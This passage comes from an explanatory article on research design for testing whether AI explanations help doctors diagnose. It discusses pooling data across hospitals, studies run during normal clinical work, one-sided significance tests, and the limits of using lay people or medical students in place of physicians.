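Shared collections could also let small groups combine their results. If five hospitals each recruited 20 dermatologists and all used the same images, AI and explanations, the combined 100 would be enough to detect an effect of the size measured in 2025. Researchers can rarely combine studies like this. Ud Din and colleagues could not calculate an average effect across their 51 studies because the images, specialties, explanations and measurements differed too much. But Spitzer's team have released their anonymised data, so others can add to them.

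Researchers can also study doctors during their normal work, so that nobody has to give up an evening. One team in the review gave 45 emergency physicians AI predictions with Grad-CAM heat maps as they read chest X-rays for signs of COVID-19. The physicians did not change their diagnoses. Such a study can run for months and collect many readings per doctor, but researchers need a hospital's consent and safeguards for patients. They also still have to show some doctors the predictions without heat maps to isolate the effect of the heat maps.

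#### One-sided tests

Researchers can also recruit fewer doctors by testing only whether an explanation helps, not whether it harms. This lowers the threshold for significance from 1.96 standard errors to 1.64 and reduces the number of doctors needed by about a fifth. Spitzer and colleagues used one-sided tests for some comparisons, including that of chain-of-thought with the diagnosis alone among general radiologists, which narrowly missed significance (p = 0.0504). A two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.10. One-sided testing is a poor trade-off in this field because explanations can plausibly make doctors less accurate, and a one-sided test for benefit doesn't distinguish a large loss of accuracy from no effect.

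### Students and lay people

Researchers who can't recruit enough physicians may want to use lay people instead. At the rates in Xu and colleagues' study, recruiting 730 lay people would take about seven weeks, while recruiting 730 physicians would take more than a year.

In Xu's results, text explanations produced the largest average gain of the four kinds of support among lay people, but the smallest among physicians. A developer who had tested only lay people would have chosen text for a product meant for doctors, and it might have been the worst option.

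The reversal is not firmly established, and Xu's team say the two experiments are not directly comparable because the tasks differed. This difference is part of the problem with substituting lay people for doctors. Lay people can't name a skin disease from hundreds of possibilities, so researchers have to simplify the task for them, and an explanation that helps someone choose between two answers may not help with an open question.

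Medical students can at least attempt the doctors' task, and Xu's team recruited twice as many students as physicians. Students are a reasonable choice when the product is for trainees, but otherwise they share some of the weakness of lay participants. In Xu's study, the students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, and Khanna and colleagues' results suggest that explanations may look better in tests with trainees than with specialists.

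Substitutes are more useful before the main experiment. Students can show whether the instructions make sense, how long each case takes and whether a heat map is legible on the screen. Their scores also give a rough estimate of how much scores vary from person to person, which researchers need for a power calculation. Researchers should then check that estimate in a small pilot with real doctors. If doctors' scores vary one and a half times as much as students', the experiment will need more than twice as many doctors as planned.
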